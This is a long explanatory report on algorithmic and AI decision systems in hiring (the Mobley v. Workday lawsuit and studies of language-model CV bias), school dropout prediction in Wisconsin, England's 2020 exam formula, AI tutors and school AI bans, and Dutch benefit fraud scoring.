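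A language model's replies vary by chance, so the same person can ask the same question twice and get different advice. Comparing two people's answers is therefore not enough to show that memory changed the advice. Researchers need to collect many replies with memory on and many with it off, then check whether replies differ more between the two sets than within each set. ChatGPT sometimes lists the chats or emails that contributed to a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may leave out other factors.

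Jain and colleagues suggest asking users to put test questions to assistants in their own accounts. ChatGPT already makes this possible, because users can choose whether its temporary chats include their memories. Such tests would show how memory changes the answers to a fixed set of questions, but researchers would need users' private chats to learn what people ask on their own or how a long conversation develops. People willing to share those chats may have less to hide than those who refuse, and may use their assistants differently. The companies could avoid this problem by switching memory off for a random group of users and publishing how the replies and the users changed.

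## Workday and the screening of job applicants

When someone applies for a job, software may score the application before a person reads it. More than 80% of US employers and nearly all of the 500 largest companies use AI tools somewhere in hiring, according to surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday, a Californian company that sells personnel software, is the defendant in *Mobley v. Workday*, the first American lawsuit to challenge such screening on a broad scale. The court has ruled several times on who can sue and whom they can sue, but has not yet decided whether the software discriminates. Most of the published evidence about bias in screening comes from research on other systems.

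### How the software rates an application

The lawsuit challenges three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the employer's job posting and the applicant's CV, compares them, and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight grades each application from A to D. According to Workday's help page *Concept*, A goes to candidates who meet or exceed the basic requirements and D to those who don't meet them. Fetch looks for people who haven't applied for the job. When an employer posts a vacancy, it searches the company's applicants from as far back as three years and shows the recruiter up to eight who might suit the job, according to Workday's *How to Use Fetch*.

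These features can affect who gets an interview without rejecting anyone. Workday suggests that recruiters with many candidates sort them by grade and start with the most qualified. Suppose 400 people apply, 50 get an A and 100 get a B, and the recruiter stops after reading 80 applications. The recruiter never reads 70 of the Bs or any of the 250 applications graded C or D. A good applicant mistakenly given a C would miss out on an interview here, but might not be harmed at an employer that gets ten applications and reads them all.

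Each employer chooses whether to switch on Workday's AI screening features, and many don't. Marbella (2026) reports in *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* that Baltimore's city government uses Workday without AI screening of CVs. Applicants usually can't tell which employers use AI screening.

Software that compares CVs with job postings can pick up bias from the data it learns from. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which Workday disputes. Some products do learn from past hiring. Dayforce, another vendor, says in *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* that its AI uses an organisation's own hiring practices to grade candidates. If an organisation's managers have rarely hired people over 50, a model that predicts their choices could learn to give such applicants lower grades. It could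 do this even without data on age, because a graduation year or a long career would reveal it.

### From one applicant to a collective

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer turned him down. He sent one application at 12.55am and had a rejection by 1.50am. He also applied for a job at Hewlett Packard that, he says, had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there.

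A hundred rejections in a row are weaker evidence than they seem, because an applicant could get them by chance. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who said that employers received more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, about one person in 2,700 would get 100 rejections in a row by chance. But the chance of an offer varies greatly between jobs, and if it were 2% for each application, about 13% of people would be rejected 100 times in a row. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests automation, but the employer may have set a simple rule, such as requiring a particular licence.

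Workday's main defence was that discrimination law covers employers and that Workday only sells software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal law counts an employer's agents as employers, and she ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate tasks such as rejecting applicants to it. She contrasted this with the maker of a spreadsheet, who takes no part in the decision when an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40.

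Lin was concerned about a gap in the law. She asked Workday to imagine a vendor that secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer could not be liable for intentional discrimination because it would not know about the screening, and if the vendor were not the employer's agent, apparently nobody would be liable.

At this stage of a case, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Lin therefore decided that Workday could be liable if its software works as Mobley says, and did not decide whether it does. She dismissed his claims that Workday meant to discriminate, which left his claims of disparate impact.

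In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which people have to choose to join. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were scored, sorted, ranked or screened by its AI but not recommended. Workday said it doesn't recommend anyone, but Lin replied that a "low" skills match could count as a refusal to recommend. She left open whether a "fair" or "good" match would. The standard of proof was low, and the order's only immediate effect was that potential members would be notified of the case. PPC Land reported that in July she extended the case to the features of HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. These include Spotlight and Fetch.

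The age claim could also fail regardless of how the software works, because the age discrimination law may not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that only employees can. Lin ruled in March 2026 that applicants can too, according to HR Dive (2026), and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, Law360 reported. A higher court could still reject the claim after a trial.

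In June 2026 Lin mostly denied Workday's request to dismiss newer parts of the lawsuit. She held that people who live and applied outside California can sue under the state's discrimination law because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its headquarters there. Workday had argued that it could not be liable under that law where the employer would not be, but the court held that an agent can be liable for its own conduct, as lawyers at Duane Morris explain in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Lin also allowed a claim by a cancer survivor with asthma, who alleges that the software can treat gaps in employment as a sign of illness. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly.

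### Workday's November filings

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). A class normally includes everyone who fits its definition, whether or not they have heard of the case. On 10 November Workday opposed certification and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The table draws on the court's orders and on Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

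| Question | Applicants allege | Workday argues | Court so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who turns applicants down? | Workday's software screens people out, sometimes automatically | Recruiters and managers at each employer do, and Workday made none of the decisions | Workday can be liable if employers delegated the task to it. Whether they did is undecided |
| Did the AI score the people who joined? | Yes | There is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority | Undecided |
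| Is there one system to judge? | The same AI system affected everyone | Two companies built the three features, using different data, and each customer configures them | Plausible enough in 2025 to notify people, but open to challenge now |
| Does the software disadvantage protected groups? | Yes, including older, Black and disabled applicants and women | No, it looks only at qualifications | Undecided |

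In its defence, Workday says that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is a good reason not to assume that AI was behind any particular rejection, but it is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most applications fail anyway. If the software cut older applicants' chance of an offer from 8% to 6%, nearly all of them would still report rejection or silence from both kinds of employer. To detect such a difference, researchers would need success rates for many applicants, including people who got jobs and had no reason to sue.

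Workday says the plaintiffs have not filled this gap. According to the company, their expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained from Workday did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. In her 2025 order, Lin had suggested estimating age from graduation year or work history.

Workday has test results that might help to settle the matter. The company says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. But according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday did not have to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results. The ruling does not show whether the results were good or bad.

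Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few could afford an expert analysis of hiring software for a case over a job they might not have got anyway.

### Language models and CVs

Researchers can test language models more easily than Workday's features, because anyone can send a model thousands of CVs. They usually compare the scores a model gives the same CV under names that suggest different races or sexes, so any consistent difference must come from the name.

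For *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs. The models tended to score women higher than men with the same qualifications, and Black men lower than white men. The gaps would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate removed most of the bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a real company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective, gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared, favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women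 over men. Models could also infer race from a candidate's college, which Mobley's lawyers suggest could have happened with his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. The models' written explanations for their choices did not reveal the bias.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), an earlier study by Wilson and Caliskan, found the reverse for both race and sex. It tested models that match CVs to job descriptions by turning both into numbers, as LinkedIn does with members and posts. White-associated names did better in 85% of the comparisons and female-associated names in only 11%. These percentages don't measure how large the advantages were.

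The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model and how an employer uses it, so a test of one product is weak evidence about another. Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias by identifying and neutralising the parts of the models' internal calculations that represented race and sex. This cut the gaps to less than 2.5%, and usually to less than 1%.

The right comparison for algorithmic screening is human hiring, which is also biased. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 invented applications to some of the country's biggest companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. That gap is similar to the ones An and colleagues found, although the two studies measured different outcomes.

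Few of these tests cover age, which is central to the Workday collective action. One exception is *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), which found that ChatGPT rated the CVs of older men most highly. That result runs counter to the plaintiffs' allegation, at least for men. When ChatGPT wrote CVs itself, it portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men in the same occupations. None of this research tested Workday's software.

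Models may also favour applicants for a reason unrelated to race, sex or age. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) report in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that language models tend to prefer CVs they wrote to equally good ones written by people or other models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their CVs with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. If 20 in 100 human-written CVs were shortlisted, 25 to 32 in 100 of those written with the employer's model would be. Simple changes to the screening process cut the preference by more than half.

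The advantage depends on guessing which model the employer uses, which has little to do with how well someone would do the job, even if the job requires good writing. It also gives applicants a reason to have AI write their CVs, and as those CVs become more alike, any screener can learn less from them.

### People who follow the recommendation

Workday mainly argues that its customers' recruiters make the decisions. How much this protects applicants depends on how often recruiters depart from the software's suggestions. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 528 people choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. The candidates included equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Some participants saw what looked like AI recommendations, which the researchers had designed to favour one racial group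 to varying degrees.

Participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations favoured either group, participants favoured that group too. If the bias was severe, they followed the recommendations in up to about 90% of cases. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand reduced biased choices by 13%.

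This is good evidence that a person who makes the final decision will not reliably remove a bias that the software introduces. It is weaker evidence of automation bias, because the main candidates were equally qualified, so participants who followed the recommendation never had to pass over a better candidate. The participants were also not recruiters filling a real job. Recruiters would have to work with whomever they chose, and might see enough recommendations to notice a pattern. But they also have hundreds of applications to get through, and many use these tools to avoid reading them all.

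### AI interviews

The best evidence in favour of AI in hiring comes from an experiment with real jobs. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview, along with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire.

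Compared with human interviews, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. About 97 of every 1,000 applicants received an offer after an AI interview, compared with 87 after a human one. Professional recruiters had predicted that AI would do worse.

The retention figure counts all applicants, so most of the increase comes from more people starting. Of those who started, about the same proportion stayed for a month in both groups. That is still a good result for the AI, because the firm hired more people without raising the rate of early departures. If the AI had merely made weak candidates look better, more of them would probably have left or lost their jobs.

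Transcripts show that the AI interviews drew out more of the information recruiters needed, which may explain why they worked. This was possibly because the AI covered the planned topics more consistently. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, and 78% of those given a choice picked the AI. Applicants reported sex discrimination about half as often after an AI interview. Those with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI, so people who expected to struggle did not seem to see it as a barrier.

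This study deserves more weight than a laboratory test of names on CVs because it followed a large number of real applicants into real jobs. However, it tested a different use of AI from Spotlight. The AI asked questions and people scored the answers, whereas Spotlight scores applicants and people may never read the applications it marks down. An interview also lets every applicant add information that a filter would not find in the written application. The results may also differ for senior jobs, or for applicants whose accents a voice system handles badly.

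A second experiment used AI to help with selection itself. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 37,000 applicants for a junior software job to either ordinary CV screening or a process that began with an AI interview. Human interviewers then assessed the candidates who got through, without knowing which route each had taken. About 53% of those from the AI route passed, compared with 29% of those from CV screening. Only a tiny fraction of the applicants reached that stage, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but AI interviews may find good candidates whom CV screening misses.

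The AI in that experiment also tended to select younger people with less experience. For a junior job, this may have helped applicants without impressive CVs, and the human interviewers evidently liked the results. But a tool that improves hiring on average can also disadvantage a protected group. In the United States, the people suing Workday would have to prove this kind of pattern, and an employer would have to justify it.

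### American rules on hiring software

No federal law specifically covers hiring software, so applicants rely on general laws against discrimination. In 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces those laws, settled what many reports called its first AI hiring case, against the tutoring company iTutorGroup. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the software asked for a date of birth and rejected women aged 55 or over and men above a separate age limit. The software was closer to Lin's spreadsheet than to Spotlight. Applicants have also tried other laws. In January 2026, a group sued Eightfold AI, a rival of Workday, arguing that its rankings are credit reports, which people have a legal right to see and correct.

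Several states have added their own rules. Since October 2025, California has explicitly applied its discrimination law to automated hiring systems and required employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell applicants when they use it. A Connecticut law that took effect on 1 October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

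New York City requires the most testing. Since July 2023 employers there have needed an independent audit, no more than a year old, of any tool that largely replaces or substantially assists human judgment in hiring. They must publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

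If a tool puts forward 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so it would not have tested the main claim of the people who joined the Workday collective.

Few employers appear to comply. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), students checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the others may not have used such tools, and an employer can decide for itself that its software assists too little to be covered by the law. Dayforce avoids the issue by not showing its grades for candidates who live in the city.

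The city can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but it relies mainly on complaints, and applicants seldom know enough to make one. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the city agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

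## Dropout prediction in Wisconsin and AI in schools

Employers use scores mainly to turn people down, while schools more often use them to decide whom to help. This use seems safer, because a pupil who gets unneeded tutoring loses little. In a federal survey covering the 2014–15 school year, 52% of the American schools that replied had an early warning system, a tool for predicting which pupils will drop out. Wisconsin ran one from 2012 to 2023. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated it in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using data on more than 200,000 pupils. They found that the system ranked pupils well by risk but did not clearly help them graduate.

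### What the score told schools

Each year the state's education agency, the Department of Public Instruction (DPI), trained a new model on five earlier year groups whose graduation results it already knew. The model used more than 40 facts about each pupil and school. These included the previous year's attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test scores, and the pupil's race, sex, disability status and family income. It also used facts about the year group, such as its size and average marks.

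Staff who logged on to a state website saw a score from 0 to 100 for each pupil in grades 6 to 9, roughly ages 11 to 15. According to Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar pupils in earlier years had graduated on time. The agency set a threshold of 78.5 and allowed a margin of error, usually about three points. If a pupil's score plus the margin was still below the threshold, the pupil was rated "high risk". Separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, moves and test results pointed to possible causes. For example, a pupil who missed more than 20 days in a year was rated high risk for attendance.

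Wisconsin DPI was less definite about what schools should do next. It recommended looking at high-risk pupils first and treating the score as a starting point for inquiry. For instance, if a high-risk pupil had poor attendance, it suggested a proven attendance programme. High school counsellors mostly used the labels to sort new pupils as they arrived. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that schools had no set rules for acting on a score, and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received.

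### Good predictions and many false alarms

Perdomo and colleagues checked the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders against what happened to them later.

| Label | Approximate score | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Above 81.5 | 83% | Nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | 75.5 to 81.5 | 6% | 83% |
| High risk | Below 75.5 | 11% | Under 70% |

The labels clearly separated pupils by risk, but more than two-thirds of the pupils labelled high-risk graduated on time. On these figures, only about half of the pupils who didn't graduate on time had been labelled high-risk. The scores put pupils in roughly the right order but were too pessimistic. Even among non-white pupils, for whom the scores were more accurate, about 80% of those who scored about 60 graduated on time. A counsellor who took the agency's explanation literally would have thought these pupils were twice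 as likely to fail to graduate on time as they were.

The errors also differed by race. In April 2023 Todd Feathers reported in The Markup, an American news site that investigates technology, that the state's own analysis had found a false alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils, and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils. Perdomo and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since the scores underestimated white pupils' chances of graduating on time the most. White pupils with an 80% chance scored about 35, while non-white pupils with the same chance scored about 60. A school that worked through its list from the lowest score would have reached these white pupils first.

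Both findings can be true if the state measured false alarms as a share of the pupils who graduated. Suppose 940 of 1,000 white pupils and 750 of 1,000 Black pupils graduate on time, which is close to Wisconsin's actual rates. The system flags 60 of the white pupils, of whom 45 graduate, and 500 of the Black pupils, of whom 325 graduate. The flag is then wrong for 75% of the flagged white pupils and 65% of the flagged Black pupils. But the system has flagged 43% of the Black graduates and only 5% of the white graduates.

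Which comparison matters more depends on what a flag does. If flagged pupils get useful help, the scores unfairly favoured white pupils over others at equal risk. If a flag mainly lowers teachers' expectations, it did so for a much larger share of the Black pupils who were on course to graduate. The evaluation did not measure teachers' expectations, so it does not show which comparison matters more.

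### Did the labels help pupils graduate?

Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off for a high-risk label. These pupils are almost identical, so any difference in their graduation rates is probably due to the label and whatever the school did about it. Comparing all labelled pupils with all unlabelled ones would be misleading, because the labelled pupils were more likely to drop out anyway.

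Among 1,888 pupils within a point of the cut-off, a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to +11.6). A moderate label instead of a low one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to +7.1). When the researchers included pupils up to two points from the cut-off, the first estimate halved to 2.4 points, and zero was still well within the confidence interval.

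This is not evidence that the system failed. A gain of five points would be large, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The method also measures only the label's effect on borderline pupils, so it would miss any benefit to pupils with very low scores. Counsellors could see the scores, and schools could choose their own threshold, so some may have treated a pupil at 75 and one at 76 the same way. If they did, the comparison would miss any benefit from the scores.

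Randomised trials elsewhere were hardly more encouraging. In one that began in 2014, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states introduced an early warning system. After a year, these schools had slightly fewer pupils who were often absent than the others, but no fewer suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

An accurate prediction helps a pupil only if someone acts on it and the action works. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023), a theoretical paper, explains why even a perfect risk score might not lead to the right action. Two pupils can have the same chance of dropping out, one because she cares for a sick parent and the other because he cannot read well. In the paper's model, measuring the underlying problem is usually a better guide to action than predicting the outcome, unless a single remedy works for everyone. Wisconsin's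 separate ratings for attendance and behaviour were a step in that direction, though an attendance rating doesn't explain why a pupil stays at home.

### What the school alone predicts

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data about 160,000 pupils and another only on facts about their schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. They then used each model to pick the 11% of another 40,000 pupils with the highest predicted risk. In the group picked with the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the group picked using only school and district facts.

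A pupil's surroundings carried most of the useful information. The state's average graduation rate was about 90%, but Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income and race, and five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. The researchers argue that the state could direct help to struggling schools instead of scoring individual pupils. This would be cheaper and easier to explain, and it would allow remedies such as smaller classes, which can't be assigned on the basis of one pupil's score.

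Their argument depends on help working equally well for both groups. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each year group, so 11% is 7,150. If help raises everyone's chance of graduating by five points, either list produces about 360 more graduates. If help instead works for one in eight of those who would otherwise not graduate on time, the individual list produces about 350 more graduates and the school-based list about 290. The school-based list also misses struggling pupils in successful districts, although staff there may have more time to notice them. The researchers warn against applying the result to very different places, such as New York City.

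In September 2023 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, cited The Markup's reporting in a study of how civil rights law fails to protect pupils from racial discrimination, according to García Mathewson (2023) in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*. The state took the scores offline on 12 October. Wisconsin DPI told districts it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs, and its letter did not mention the criticism. The on-time graduation rate reached a record 92% in 2024–25, according to Wisconsin DPI's *New, certified student data available on DPI’s WISEdash Public Portal*. Those graduates had already passed through the grades that received the scores, so the record rate doesn't show that schools can do without them.

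### England's exam grades in 2020

Wisconsin's scores were advice, whereas in England in 2020 a formula decided pupils' results. The pandemic had led the government to cancel A-levels, the exams at about age 18 that determine most university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to propose a grade for each pupil and to rank the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, its formula then worked in three steps:

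1. It took the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject from 2017 to 2019.
2. It adjusted them if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse than their predecessors in earlier exams.
3. It gave out the resulting set of grades in the order of the teacher's ranking.

If the first two steps produced two A grades for a class of 20, the pupil ranked third got a B even if the teacher had proposed five As, because the formula did not use the proposed grades. When results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than teachers had proposed and about 2% were higher. After protests, the government withdrew the formula on 17 August and let pupils keep the higher of the formula's grade and the teacher's.

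Ofqual had reason to adjust teachers' proposed grades, which would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25% in 2019 to about 38% and been unfair to pupils in other years. But its formula could not correct this generosity evenly, because the past results of three or four pupils are a poor guide to the results of the next three or four. Ofqual therefore used the teacher's grades unchanged for classes of up to about five, and gave them partial weight for classes of about five to 15. As a result, pupils in small classes benefited more from generous grading than pupils in larger ones.

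Small classes are more common in private schools, so the rule for small classes favoured these schools even though it did not refer to them. Under the formula, the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 points at state comprehensives and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, which tend to have large classes. Class size may not explain the whole difference.

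Schools' past results are good predictors in both England and Wisconsin. They can be a reasonable guide for deciding where a state should send extra counsellors, because the worst likely error is helping someone who would have managed without it. But an individual's grade shouldn't be based on them, since an excellent pupil at a school with weak results cannot change what earlier pupils did. England's errors were discovered much faster than Wisconsin's, because all pupils saw their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected.

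### When a model knows who the pupil is

A language model can use details about a pupil to produce comments, marks or advice. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested whether those details change the feedback on identical work. They gave four models 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders and varied the description of the writer. When the description mentioned race, a disability or learning English, the feedback often contained more praise and less substantial criticism, which gives those pupils less to learn from.

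Warr, Oster and Isaac (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT mark identical passages with different descriptions of the pupil. Scores differed when the description only hinted at race, for example through the type of school, but there was no significant difference between pupils explicitly described as Black and as white. A teacher who tested the tool using only those explicit labels would therefore have missed the bias.

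Leaving out a pupil's race does not guarantee equal treatment either. In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (2024), Johnson and Zhang had GPT-4o mark about 13,000 essays on a six-point scale without telling it the writers' race. Its marks were lower than human markers' by about 0.9 points overall and 1.1 points for Asian American pupils. The human markers could be the biased ones, but switching to this system would still have changed which pupils got the best marks.

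Bias in behaviour plans is especially serious because the plans influence how staff respond to a child for months. In 2025 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, asked AI tools from Google and MagicSchool to write behaviour plans for pupils, using names associated with either Black or white children. The plans differed between the two groups, but no single plan looked biased, so a teacher who asked for only one would be unlikely to notice. Both companies said they could not reproduce the result, and Google turned off a shortcut for creating such plans while it tested further.

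All these tests used models that companies have since replaced, so the size and direction of any bias may have changed. A school could repeat the tests on its own software by submitting the same essay with several descriptions of the writer.

### Trials of AI tutors

The simplest way to adapt teaching to a pupil is to choose what they practise next. In a trial in Taiwan, high school pupils did better when software used a language model's analysis of their behaviour to order their practice problems than when everyone had the same order. A November 2026 Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues includes the trial. This comparison tests the personalisation itself, whereas a trial that compares an AI tutor with a textbook also tests the quizzes, explanations and novelty that come with the tutor.

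Other trials show that an AI tutor can easily hinder learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help largely avoided the harm, but pupils who used it did no better in the exam than those who had used no AI. Withholding answers does not always help, however. In a trial with American college students that Walker and colleagues describe, students who received the correct answer and an explanation immediately learned more than those whose chatbot first offered encouragement and hints.

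The rules around an AI tutor can matter as much as the tutor itself. When researchers added an AI tutor to a maths platform for American middle schools, pupils improved on the material they had practised only if the platform made them answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Overall, pupils did not improve significantly on a later test. In Spain, university students did better on a reading test when software decided whether and when they could use AI than when they could use it freely, but they did no better than students who had no AI.

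One American trial tested a system similar to Wisconsin's. Some teachers received AI summaries of their pupils' assignments. The summaries listed pupils who might need more support and suggested what to review. These teachers' pupils were more likely to start and finish assignments, but class scores did not rise.

Walker and colleagues searched a repository of 1,686 papers on AI in education and found 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect, up from 20 in their March review. The proportion is small partly because many of the papers describe tools or survey users. But of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 used an experimental or similar design, and only 32 of those met the standard. The first screening was automated, so it may have missed some good studies.

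Pupils or students used the AI in 42 of the 52 studies, and most of the newer ones took place in colleges. Only five of the new studies of tools for pupils took place in American schools, and the earlier review had found none. The review tentatively concludes that AI helps more when it explains or guides practice than when it does the work for the learner, though neither use helps consistently. It found little evidence on whether AI widens or narrows gaps between pupils, and none that gains last long. Schools buying an AI tutor today therefore have little evidence for predicting how it will affect their own pupils.

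### Restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

In a 2025 survey by RAND, an American research organisation, 54% of middle and high school pupils said they used AI for school, according to Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*. On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted the use of AI.

Los Angeles imposed a one-year moratorium on generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text or images, on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 pupils, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. Software blocks the tools on school laptops and tablets, according to Dale (2026) in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. The district had once been an enthusiast. In March 2024 it launched Ed, its own AI platform for tailoring education to each pupil, which later failed, Blume (2026) notes in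 *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*. The block does not reach pupils' own phones. It may also be hard to maintain on school devices, because Google has announced that schools must opt in to AI if they want to use its search engine. The district was reviewing that announcement in November, according to Yu (2026) in *How will LAUSD respond to Google’s AI mandate?*

New York City's one-year ban on generative AI in schools covers pupils up to eighth grade, nearly 600,000 children (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). It applies to chatbots and to tutors that respond to prompts, though eight days before term the city had not said exactly which products it affected (Chalkbeat, *NYC’s new school AI ban explained*, 2026). Pupils with disabilities and those learning English can still use the tools they need. The ban does not cover older software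 that only chooses the next maths question from a fixed set, because that software is not generative.

New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* says that staff may use AI to plan lessons but not to grade, monitor behaviour, or make decisions about pupils, such as placement and graduation. Its definition of AI includes software that makes predictions, so the rule would probably stop a school from letting a score like Wisconsin's determine who gets help.

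Up to 50,000 New York high school pupils can try one of five approved tools, most of them for less than an hour a week. One tool, Edia, coaches pupils through maths problems step by step for up to 20 minutes a week. The city is preparing what it calls a limited evaluation, and an advisory group will recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027. Any high school may apply, so the schools that join will probably be keener on AI than the rest. If more apply than the city can accept, it could choose by lottery and compare the later work, done without AI, of pupils at the schools that were and weren't chosen.

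## Benefit fraud scoring in the Netherlands

Schools usually flag pupils to help them, but a benefits office that flags a claimant usually starts an investigation. The best-known failure of benefit fraud scoring is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority demanded large repayments from tens of thousands of parents, often over small mistakes, and treated many of them as fraudsters. The government resigned over it in January 2021. The authority used a risk score that discriminated against people without Dutch nationality, but the score accounts for only part of the damage.

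### How a claim came under suspicion

The main source on how the score worked is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. About 583,000 households received childcare benefit at the time. The benefits office, part of the tax authority, pays parents before it can check their claims and takes back any overpayment later. From 2011 politicians pushed the office to concentrate on fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and kept most of the money.

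In 2013 the office began to score claims automatically, using a model it had trained on past claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery, to give each claim a score between 0 and 1. One employee told the regulator that officials checked the 100 highest-scoring claims each month, but the office said they checked nearly all claims above 0.8 and then the next highest. The model predicted mistakes of any kind, so a high score was not evidence that a parent had lied.

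Officials who opened a flagged file could see that the claim had scored highly but not which indicators had raised the score, so they had nothing specific to check. This may have encouraged automation bias. During the review, the office could withhold payment and ask the parent for documents. If the documents were in order, it paid what it owed.

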